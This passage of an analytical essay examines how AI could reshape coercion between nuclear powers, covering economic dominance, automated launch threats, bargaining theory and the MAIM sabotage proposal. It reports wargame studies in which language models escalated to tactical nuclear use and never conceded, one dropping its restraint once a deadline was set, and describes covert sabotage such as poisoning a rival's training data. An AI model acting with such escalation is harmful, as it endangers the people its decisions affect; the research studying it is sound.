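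### Outgrowing everyone else

The third route needs no attack. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could come to dominate the world economy without breaking any international norms. The supply of workers normally limits an economy's growth. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output, and its growth rate may keep rising. A bigger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one, and its share of world output would rise.

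Davidson models this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the speed. If *k* is 0.001, a leader that starts with 60 percent of world output grows at 6 percent a year at first, while the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, grows at 4 percent.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
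|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output before the end of year 17, so it can't describe a real economy for that long. But it shows how a modest lead could turn into dominance late and suddenly.

The leader needs more than half of world output to begin with, because if it has less, the other countries can trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70 percent. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, going from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more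 than half of world output.

Most economists don't expect growth to accelerate like this. Results from a RAND model covering 2025 to 2045 suggest that adopting AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. If every country's baseline growth were 2 percent and only the United States got that boost, its share of world output would rise from 25 percent to about 41 percent in 20 years, which would be an enormous change but still less than half.

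The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. A delay in copying sets them back further the faster the leader is growing. Coefficient Giving compares this to cyclists going downhill, where a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance. If output doubles every year, roughly the rate Davidson expects for physical capital soon after AGI, an otherwise equal follower three months behind has 84 percent of the leader's output. If output doubles every month, the follower has only an eighth.

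To keep its technology from spreading, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling it. Davidson expects those companies to compete hard for foreign customers, because most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. American policy currently favors exports too. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which left many countries far behind, and presents technology exports as a way to establish American dominance. Those exports could earn the United States money and influence, but they would make it harder for the country to outgrow the countries that buy them.

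A country that grows by building factories on its own land neither takes anything from its rivals nor coerces them. Such growth is hard to deter with nuclear weapons, since there is no invasion to answer and no obvious day on which to act. But growth alone doesn't give the country anything its rivals own. It would still have to buy those things, take them, or threaten its rivals into giving them up, although its wealth would make all three easier.

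Unowned resources are different, because the leader could take them without anyone else's help. Davidson's main example is space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would dominate the world economy. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies, but a country could choose to break it if others couldn't enforce it. The first country to arrive would be using brute force only if it kept others out, and it would have little need to do that if its rivals lacked the rockets to get there.

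It is less clear that the leader could get nearly everything. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the resources in space, particularly if others saw what was at stake and hurried to claim their share. Davidson doesn't settle this, but he points out that a lead in technology should eventually disappear, because once the leader reaches the limits of what is possible, the others can catch up. If the leader has claimed the solar system by then, its advantage could be permanent.

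### The unknown threshold

All of this assumes that the leading state can tell which gains its rival will tolerate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the main objection, that it is very hard to predict when a demand stops being "sub-nuclear". That point may depend on the rival leader's pride, on domestic politics or on whether the government thinks it will survive, so one leader could overreact to a small provocation when another would absorb a great deal of pain.

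Neither small stakes nor a weapon's design can guarantee that a conflict will stay below the nuclear threshold. In 1969, China and the Soviet Union fought over an island of less than one square kilometre, and within months the Soviet Union was making nuclear threats. Hendrycks and colleagues call a cyberweapon that wrecks infrastructure subnuclear, but the United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might consider using nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack on its civilian population or infrastructure. The victim decides what counts as subnuclear, and may not know where it draws the line until it is attacked.

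The usual reply is that the leader can find out by going slowly. Maass quotes Schelling's advice on testing a commitment, which is to trespass a little and, if the other side resists, pretend it was an accident. The attacker learns something about what its rival cares about even if the attempt fails. Western governments did something similar when they armed Ukraine in stages and watched how Russia reacted. In June 2022, Colas remarked that they had already crossed many of Russia's declared red lines and that Russia had done nothing.

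Going slowly is less of a safeguard than it seems. Suppose the leader knows only that its rival's threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 100 units of loss, with every point equally likely. Taking 30 units then has a 30 percent chance of crossing the threshold, whether the leader takes them in one step or thirty. Small steps help only if the rival gives warning before its threshold is crossed, for example by dispersing its missiles, and the leader believes it. But governments bluff, and each empty warning makes the next one easier to ignore.

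A series of steps that didn't lead to nuclear war is weak evidence that the next one is safe. If each step carried a 3 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance of taking twenty steps without one would still be more than half. An AI that could accurately predict how the rival's leaders would respond would reduce the uncertainty, though those leaders might also have AI advising them on how to be hard to predict.

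I think the objection rules out an AI leader taking an unlimited amount this way, because the risk grows with the total taken. But it doesn't defeat the weaker argument as a whole. A cautious leader could stop well short of anything its rival might see as vital and still gain more than any state has gained since 1945, especially through growth, which doesn't require crossing a border.

### What nuclear weapons would still protect

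Nobody could safely invade a nuclear-armed state that fell far behind in AI, or overthrow its government by force. The state could also still bargain over anything for which it would plausibly risk a nuclear war. Rodriguez, summarizing her interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani, says AI has a limited ability to confer *total* dominance as long as rivals can retaliate.

Goldstein and Salib argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. For instance, it probably couldn't credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Seeing this, some of its allies would make their own arrangements with the winner.

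Between 1989 and 1991, the Soviet Union lost its hold on Eastern Europe and then broke apart, while it still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* attributes this partly to the cost of an arms race with a richer rival, and predicts that Russia will face something similar if American and Chinese factories begin to copy themselves. Russia's oil and trade would matter less and less, until nuclear weapons were almost its only source of influence.

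Smaller nuclear powers would be even less able to resist. North Korea depends on China for oil and food, and a leader that controls such supplies can coerce a country by threatening to withhold them. The country could respond with a nuclear threat, but carrying it out would bring destruction without providing food. According to the essay, countries in this position can be expected to become vassals in the long run, even while keeping their warheads.

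Even a rival's homeland might not stay protected by its nuclear weapons forever. A leading state with more than 90 percent of world output could afford far more sensors and interceptors than its rivals could afford missiles. After decades of gains that no one would fight over, it could eventually pay for the disarming strike it had avoided at the start.

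## Threats made by machines and against machines

A state that falls far behind in AI can still protect itself with nuclear weapons, but only if its rival fears what they would do. AI might weaken that fear without disabling any warheads. It might also make some threats more credible, because a response controlled by a computer doesn't depend on a person who might back down.

### The unmanned vehicle

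In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling ends his comparison of vehicles at an intersection by remarking that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle." An empty car rolling downhill values nothing, so the only way to stop it is to block it.

Schelling evidently had in mind a vehicle with nobody in control, but computers now control many unmanned vehicles. A pedestrian can stop a driverless taxi by stepping in front of it. The taxi feels no fear, but it stops because its makers programmed it to avoid collisions. A threat of damage can therefore work on a machine if its program can recognise that the damage is coming and treats it as something to avoid.

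*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply once intelligent machines are involved. That seems too strong, because Schelling's account requires only a victim that can feel pain "or has something to lose", and most machines belong to somebody who does. As with Churchill and the Londoners, it matters whose decision the threat has to change. A threat to shoot down a drone cannot frighten the drone, but its commander may call it back because it is expensive, because it is needed for a later mission, or because soldiers on the ground depend on it for warning.

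A threat to destroy a drone fails if the commander never expected to get it back. An attack drone that explodes on its target will be lost anyway, so the defender has to stop it by force or threaten something else the commander values. The threat also fails if the commander has lost contact with the drone, because he cannot recall it even if he wants to. A machine operating alone on fixed orders comes closest to Schelling's unmanned vehicle.

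Using machines also affects how an opponent judges the state that sends them. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argues that fighting reveals how capable each side is and how much it is willing to lose. A government that sends soldiers shows that it will risk their lives, but if it sends robots instead, its opponent may conclude that it doesn't care enough to risk anything more. Gartzke therefore expects automation to make wars more frequent but less decisive.

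By the same reasoning, robots would probably make a poor tripwire. A garrison of machines in West Berlin might have fought better than the American soldiers there, but a president could have accepted its loss.

Gartzke also expects automation to weaken inhibitions against attacking civilians, because if losing machines doesn't hurt a government enough to change its mind, its enemies will look for something that does. An army can win by brute force by destroying only robots, but to coerce a government it has to threaten something that somebody values.

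Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar who surveyed 259 foreign military officers between 2015 and 2017, sees an advantage for the coercer where Gartzke sees a weakness. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she argues that a state with armed drones can carry out threats against a state without them while losing almost nothing itself. The two views are compatible if we distinguish threats to continue an attack from threats to escalate it. A state that loses only a few drones a week can believably threaten to go on bombing for years. But those years of bombing would reveal little about whether it would accept heavy losses, so they would not make a nuclear threat more believable.

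### Whether automation makes a state harder to hurt

A reader's comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* applies this idea to whole countries. A country can spread its AI infrastructure over many sites and keep copies of its AI systems, so it can restore any that an attack destroys. In the extreme case, an AI might accept the destruction of 99 percent of its own side as long as the enemy lost everything, since the surviving 1 percent could rebuild without opposition.

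In reply, the author extends the argument to human leaders. Once machines have taken over the work, leaders no longer need civilians to keep the economy running. If the leaders are also safe, they may be more willing to put civilians at risk. The author thinks they are more likely to take greater risks in disputes than to start a nuclear war on purpose. For example, they might demand a bigger share of the Moon and blunder into a war over it.

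If this is right, a state could escape nuclear deterrence without finding its rival's submarines. The rival's missiles would still arrive, but they would no longer destroy enough of what the state's leaders cared about to deter them.

A calculation shows how much would have to change. A state with a stake *V* of 10 and a loss *N* of 990 in a nuclear war accepts a risk of up to *V*/(*V* + *N*), or 1 percent. Of that loss, 600 is for the people who would die and 390 is for factories, data centres and other property. If dispersal and copies let the state restore nine tenths of the property, *N* falls to 639 and the limit rises only to about 1.5 percent. If its leaders instead give civilian lives a tenth of their former weight, *N* falls to 450 and the limit rises to about 2.2 percent. If both things happen, *N* falls to 99 and the limit rises to about 9 percent.

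With these figures, neither change matters much without the other, because a state that can rebuild its factories still has its people to lose, and leaders who care little about their people still have industry to lose.

Both halves of the argument are open to doubt. Software is easy to copy, but a stored AI system cannot run without chips and electricity. Large data centres are at known addresses, and the power stations and chip factories they depend on take years to replace. A country could spread all of this out and bury some of it, but this would be expensive. Gartzke points out that a society that lost its industry, infrastructure and information systems would suffer badly even if the attack itself killed nobody. An automated country might suffer more than today's countries would, because its people would have forgotten how to manage without the machines. The comment also leaves out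 third countries. A state that had lost 99 percent of what it owned would be weak compared with any neighbour that had stayed out of the war.

The claim about leaders has some support from Gartzke, who observes that advanced societies value human life highly and gives the scarcity of labour as one reason. If that were the only reason, automation would remove it. But governments already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again, and no democracy treats them as expendable. They vote, and other people love them. Pimpale, who thinks AI could make a disarming strike possible, nevertheless notes that American and Soviet leaders had serious humanitarian reservations about nuclear war, so lost tax revenue was not their only concern.

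Leaders also have their own lives and families to think about. A deep bunker may protect a president from the blast, but he would come out to a ruined capital and might not stay president for long. The argument is strongest for a ruler who is physically safe, doesn't answer to voters, and doesn't much care about the people above ground. Such rulers have existed without AI, but automation would remove one of their remaining reasons to keep their subjects alive.

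It would also give them an advantage in bargaining. According to the essay, a state that values its civilians is easier to threaten, so in a crisis between two states, the more callous one could accept more risk.

### Leaving the decision to a computer

The indifference that makes a machine hard to threaten could also make its owner's threats more believable. As Ellsberg pointed out, a victim may doubt a threat that would also hurt the person making it, but that harm won't deter a computer unless somebody programs it to take the harm into account. A leader who hands a computer the decision to launch is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, Schelling's illustration of how giving up control can help a person win.

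Governments have mostly considered automatic launch as a way to guarantee retaliation after a disarming strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that an aggressor could also use it, for example by invading a neighbour and then announcing that its computers will launch a nuclear weapon if anyone intervenes.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports three survey experiments in Britain that tested whether people would give way to a nuclear threat that a machine would carry out. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, but didn't mention nuclear weapons. In the other versions, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO did so.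 He either kept control of the launch or left it to an AI system that would carry it out automatically. British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public answered questions about the vague warning and then about one of the explicit threats. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 percent after the vague warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent.

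People who read about the automated system put the chance of a nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20 percent, compared with 10.9 percent).

The wording may have helped, since one sentence stressed that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In February 2024 the researchers removed that sentence and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people. The automated threat was still more believable, but the difference in people's willingness to give way was no longer statistically significant.

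The third experiment, in October 2024, is the most valuable because its subjects were 117 members of Parliament. Each of them read all three versions.

| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
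| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs found the automated threat no more believable than the ordinary nuclear threat, but were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that such a strange threat would be a better excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but they differ from the original theory, which held that automation works by making the threat more credible. The average MP still leaned towards crossing the line, even when facing the automated threat.

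*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* says that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but only the first experiment clearly found both effects. The second found greater credibility, and the third found greater willingness to back down.

A victim's reason to comply with a threat depends on the gap between *q*, the chance of being hurt after refusing, and *r*, the chance of being hurt after complying. In the first experiment, automation raised the public's estimate of *q* by about 12 points. But it also raised their estimate of *r*, the chance that Russia would launch by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line, by about 13 points. The gap didn't grow, so by this measure automation gave people no extra reason to comply.

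They became more willing to comply anyway. Perhaps they hoped that Russia would switch the system off once NATO complied, or perhaps they didn't compare the risk of an accident if NATO complied with the risk if it refused. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident might help the coercer by making the situation seem more dangerous. That fear should persuade a careful government to comply only if complying makes an accident less likely.

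Explicit nuclear threats also worked against Russia by making the public see it as more dangerous, increasing support for military spending and reducing support for nuclear disarmament. Automation didn't significantly add to these effects. A government already willing to make an explicit nuclear threat would therefore lose little more, at least in foreign public opinion, by putting a computer in charge.

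The experiments don't test whether a government could convince the other side that the computer really has control, which is the hardest step. Everyone can see a steering wheel fly out of a car, but nobody outside a government can see whether its launch software contains a hidden override, and a leader would have every reason to keep one. The intelligence reports in the scenario removed this doubt for the respondents. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that real uncertainty could weaken the threat.

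They recommend international limits on AI in nuclear command. They say that China, France, Britain and the United States have already made such policy commitments, but their list does not include Russia, the aggressor in their scenario.

### Nuclear crises between language models

Nobody has put an AI in charge of a real nuclear crisis, but researchers can simulate one. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in February 2026. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash from Google and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

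On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended move and then chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, picking from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war. Each move also had a small chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that made the move was told it was an accident.

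Both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95 percent of the games. Many went much further.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit the enemy's homeland. The percentages come from small samples. Each model played a side only 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so Claude's 86 percent is 12 times out of 14. GPT-5.2's two all-out wars were accidents. In one, it chose a wider campaign of tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but the rules turned the move into a full nuclear attack. Only Gemini chose all-out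 war deliberately, and it did so once.

Threats usually failed. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves, counting both signals and actual strikes, and after 18 percent of those that reached the use of tactical weapons. Counter-escalation was more common. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times.

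Human governments don't give way to most threats either, so these results are weak evidence that machines cannot be coerced. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed states got full compliance with 20 percent of their real compellent threats. That figure and the models' rate measure different things, since a model could count as de-escalating if it merely attacked less fiercely.

The rules also favoured escalation. When the two sides chose different levels, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Victory didn't depend on how many people survived. A model that conceded would usually have lost territory, and nothing stopped its opponent from pressing on next turn. Coercion needs assurance that conceding will end the threat, but the game offered little more than the opponent's word. The models' refusal to concede may therefore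 show only that they were playing to win.

No model tried a token concession in 329 turns, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have made it harder for the models to capitulate than to escalate, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. We can't tell from the games which explanation is right.

GPT-5.2 provides the clearest evidence about what restrains a machine. In games without a deadline, it was cautious, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of them and losing every game against another model. When a scenario set a deadline, after which a losing side would have lost for good, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its games. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and failed to predict the change. Payne thinks its caution probably came from training that rewards models for avoiding harmful answers, though he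 can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. Whatever the cause, GPT-5.2 acted as if nuclear war were a serious loss but permanent defeat were a worse one.

A rival trying to deter a machine like this would need to know what its makers had trained it to avoid and what it had been instructed to protect. A coercer needs the same kind of knowledge about a human opponent, but a software update could change the machine's priorities overnight.

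### How much depends on the wording

Payne's study ran few games, and its models played fictional countries. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulated a real dispute, the American campaign to acquire Greenland from Denmark. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the United States would get the island "one way or the other", and he refused to rule out military or economic force. In 3,604 games, eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada.

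All eight models escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. When the prompt emphasised international law and the Greenlanders' right to decide their own future, escalation returned almost to its usual level. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 percent of the games without technical faults, and only three of the eight models achieved this. The most successful, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, did so by negotiating entirely through Denmark. Mentioning coercion also halved the chance of a peaceful outcome.

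Adl and Williams treat the project as a test of the models, which is safer than concluding from it that pressure on Greenland would backfire. The same models behaved differently because the researchers described the same dispute differently. With thousands of games, we can be fairly sure that the wording mattered, but running more games wouldn't show whether Danish ministers would react the same way.

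Neither project included human players, which makes the results hard to interpret. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That suggests people would use nuclear weapons less often than the models did in Payne's games. But the experts were also playing a game, and none of them expected to die from a bad decision. Human leaders have never used nuclear weapons in a crisis between nuclear powers, so there is no real-world rate to compare with the models' 86, 79 and 64 percent.

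Such games are better for finding weaknesses in a particular system. If a model is cautious until someone mentions a deadline, or calm until someone mentions coercion, its makers can easily discover this and try to fix it. They would have to repeat the test for each new model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Payne ran his tournament, as he expected they soon would. These may be more or less restrained than the ones he tested, and his results don't show which.

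Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* agrees that armed forces are adopting AI rapidly but not for that purpose. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. But an AI can affect a crisis without launch authority. Payne expects such systems to help choose targets, judge how far an enemy will escalate and draft messages to the other side. If a president asked one how a rival would respond to a threat, the answer might depend on whether an aide had typed in a deadline.

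## Bargaining and sabotage when one side may soon be able to take what it wants

A state that could take a province by force would usually still prefer its owner to hand it over. Even an easy conquest uses up money and equipment, and it may damage what the conqueror wanted. The loser also has a reason to settle, because a deal spares it the fighting and may leave it with something. Both sides therefore still have reason to bargain when one can take what it wants, though the terms change.

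### How the option to take changes the terms

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational governments ever fight when both sides know they will lose something by it. He imagines two players who can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. It is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so neither should accept less. Any division that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than fighting, and Fearon calls these divisions the bargaining range. The range exists because fighting destroys value that the players could have shared.

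The same reasoning applies to a state that leads in AI. Let whatever is in dispute be worth 1, let *p* be the leader's chance of winning a war over it, and let *c* be what the war would cost the leader. The leader expects *p* − *c* from fighting and won't settle for less, so the most its rival can keep is

1 − *p* + *c*.

| Situation | *p* | *c* | Most the rival can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides are evenly matched | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
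| The leader would almost certainly win, but at a high cost | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| The leader would almost certainly win, at almost no cost | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| As above, but with a 10 percent chance of retaliation that costs five times the prize | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

If AI moves the leader from even odds to near-certain victory with almost no losses, the rival's best possible terms fall from 0.7 to 0.06 before anyone uses force. A rival that accepts those terms is still complying, and the leader has coerced it by denial.

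The harm a state would suffer in winning matters as much as its chance of winning. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, with which a state would almost certainly get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, with which it would get its way and suffer negligible harm. A rival with a few surviving warheads may be unable to prevent a decisive advantage but can still prevent an overwhelming one. In the table, even a 10 percent chance of retaliation raises what the rival can keep from 0.06 to 0.56.

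The leader also has to convince its rival that the odds have changed. Suppose the rival still thinks the two sides are evenly matched and that a war would cost it 0.2. It expects 0.3 from fighting and will refuse anything less, but the leader will leave it no more than 0.06. No deal can satisfy both, so the leader has to fight for what the rival would have given up if it had known the real odds.

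Fearon describes a similar failure before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's forces were better than Russia believed, but Russia had no reason to trust Japan's claims about them, and Japan might have spoiled its war plan by revealing it. Strength in AI may be even harder to demonstrate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellite images can show roughly how much computing power a data centre has, but not which algorithms it runs.

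### Why the weaker side may attack first

Now suppose the two sides are evenly matched today, but both expect AI to let the leader win later with almost no losses. If the rival fights now, it expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If it waits, it can keep at most 0.06, so it does better to attack now.

The leader would like to prevent this by promising to leave its rival, say, 0.4 whatever happens. Both sides would gain, since the leader too expects only 0.3 from a war today. But once the leader can get 0.94 by fighting, nothing will stop it from breaking the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself not to break it later. Coercion needs assurance, which here would have to come from a state that will soon be much stronger than it is now.

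This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, and need not expect an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this problem produced the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

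*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how large a shift in power has to be to make bargaining fail. If both sides care enough about the future, they will fight when the shift is larger than what they would together save by avoiding war. In the example, what the leader can secure by fighting rises from 0.3 to 0.94, a shift of 0.64. Avoiding war today saves each side 0.2, or 0.4 in total. Because the shift is larger than this total, no promise the leader could keep would be enough to prevent war.

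This comparison assumes that the later settlement lasts, and that the result of a war today would last just as long. It also ignores whatever the rival gets before the balance shifts. Suppose the disputed thing yields the same value every year for 20 years, and the leader offers its rival all of that value until the shift.

- If the shift comes after one year, the rival gets 0.05 of the total from that year and at most 6 percent of the rest, or about 0.11 altogether. It does better to attack for 0.3.
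- If the shift comes after six years, the rival can get 0.3 from those years and about 0.04 afterwards. That is more than 0.3, so a deal is possible.

A shift in power is therefore more dangerous if it is sudden or if the resulting advantage is permanent. A rival that expected to catch up within a few months would have much less reason to fight, unless the leader could use those months to make its gains permanent.

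Superintelligence could make the problem unusually severe. States usually have some reason to keep treaties, because breaking them can mean losing trade and allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer need to fear such losses. Its rivals might be happy with a share of the wealth that superintelligence created if they could be sure of getting it, but they would have to depend on that state's goodwill. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise think preventive war is especially plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate.

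Governments have often lived with dangerous shifts in power without attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither. Israel did bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which Goldstein cites in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

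Attacking a nuclear power would do the attacker much more harm. If the harm to the rival from fighting now were 0.45 instead of 0.2, it would expect only 0.05 from war, slightly less than the 0.06 it would expect from waiting. The danger is that it may find an option less harmful to itself than war. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that a state might attack only the other side's data centres and chip factories, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the conflict limited.

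### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this temptation into a form of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. Under MAIM, any state that made a bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already in this position, but that governments should make it more stable.

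*Superintelligence Strategy* describes increasingly severe measures a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state would begin by spying on the project. Next it might secretly corrupt the training data or bribe an insider to tamper with the model, and then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

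The threat is coercion because it succeeds only if the rival decides to hold back, while the sabotage is brute force because it can stop a training run whatever the rival decides. Most of the ladder consists of threats to make the project fail, which is denial, while threats against other targets are punishment.

This makes MAIM less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that MAIM is about preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of retaliation, because sabotage removes a danger to the country that carries it out. A country that has already lost its cities gains nothing by destroying someone else's, so people may doubt that it would retaliate.

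Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it. This is true when the sabotage serves as a warning that the project will fail. But a victim that doesn't know who is attacking it can't tell whose demands to meet, or whether meeting them would end the attacks.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raise a more serious problem. A state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its AI project or has it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Suppose a state would lose 10 by giving up the project and 13 if sabotage succeeded, including 3 in wasted spending. Complying is better only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 10/13, or about 77 percent. If sabotage would only delay the project, for a total loss of 7, even certain sabotage would not persuade the state to stop. The saboteur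 would have to threaten a worse punishment, which would increase the risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. Its rivals could also reserve the worst sabotage for the most dangerous methods, giving the state a reason to choose safer ones. If it kept racing anyway, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a good defence of sabotage as brute force, but in making it, Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede that the threat may not work as coercion.

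Sabotage is also limited as brute force, because the victim can rebuild unless it is attacked repeatedly or agrees not to. But even a temporary delay could change who is ahead. The American lead over China is roughly three or four months by public measurements, so a six-month delay to American projects alone would put China ahead. The United States would then have the same reason to sabotage Chinese projects. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to agree to slow down.

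### Credibility, red lines and feasibility

Delaney divides the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three steps and gives each a rough probability:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

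Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show that each step could fail separately. The first step depends on what Chinese leaders believe as well as on what AI can do, because a government that doesn't expect the balance to shift has no reason to attack before it does. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

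Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats several objections he made earlier with two RAND colleagues. They do not find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They add that if a state reached superintelligence before it was attacked, it could use that superintelligence to block the attack.

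Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spy agencies and military hackers already prepare for such operations, even when the stakes are low. They also expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney adds that a state could show it was serious by escalating one step at a time.

The number of targets a saboteur would have to hit depends on its aim. Destroying a country's whole AI industry might well take hundreds of strikes, but delaying its most advanced training run might take only one successful intrusion. Mazarr's objection is therefore strongest against bombing and weakest against covert sabotage, which is also the kind of sabotage least likely to decide the outcome.

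The critics also ask what exactly would trigger an attack. No single event marks the arrival of superintelligence in the unmistakable way that an explosion marks the use of a nuclear weapon. Delaney suggests that the leader could use salami tactics, adding chips and enlarging its training runs so gradually that its rival never saw an obvious moment to act.

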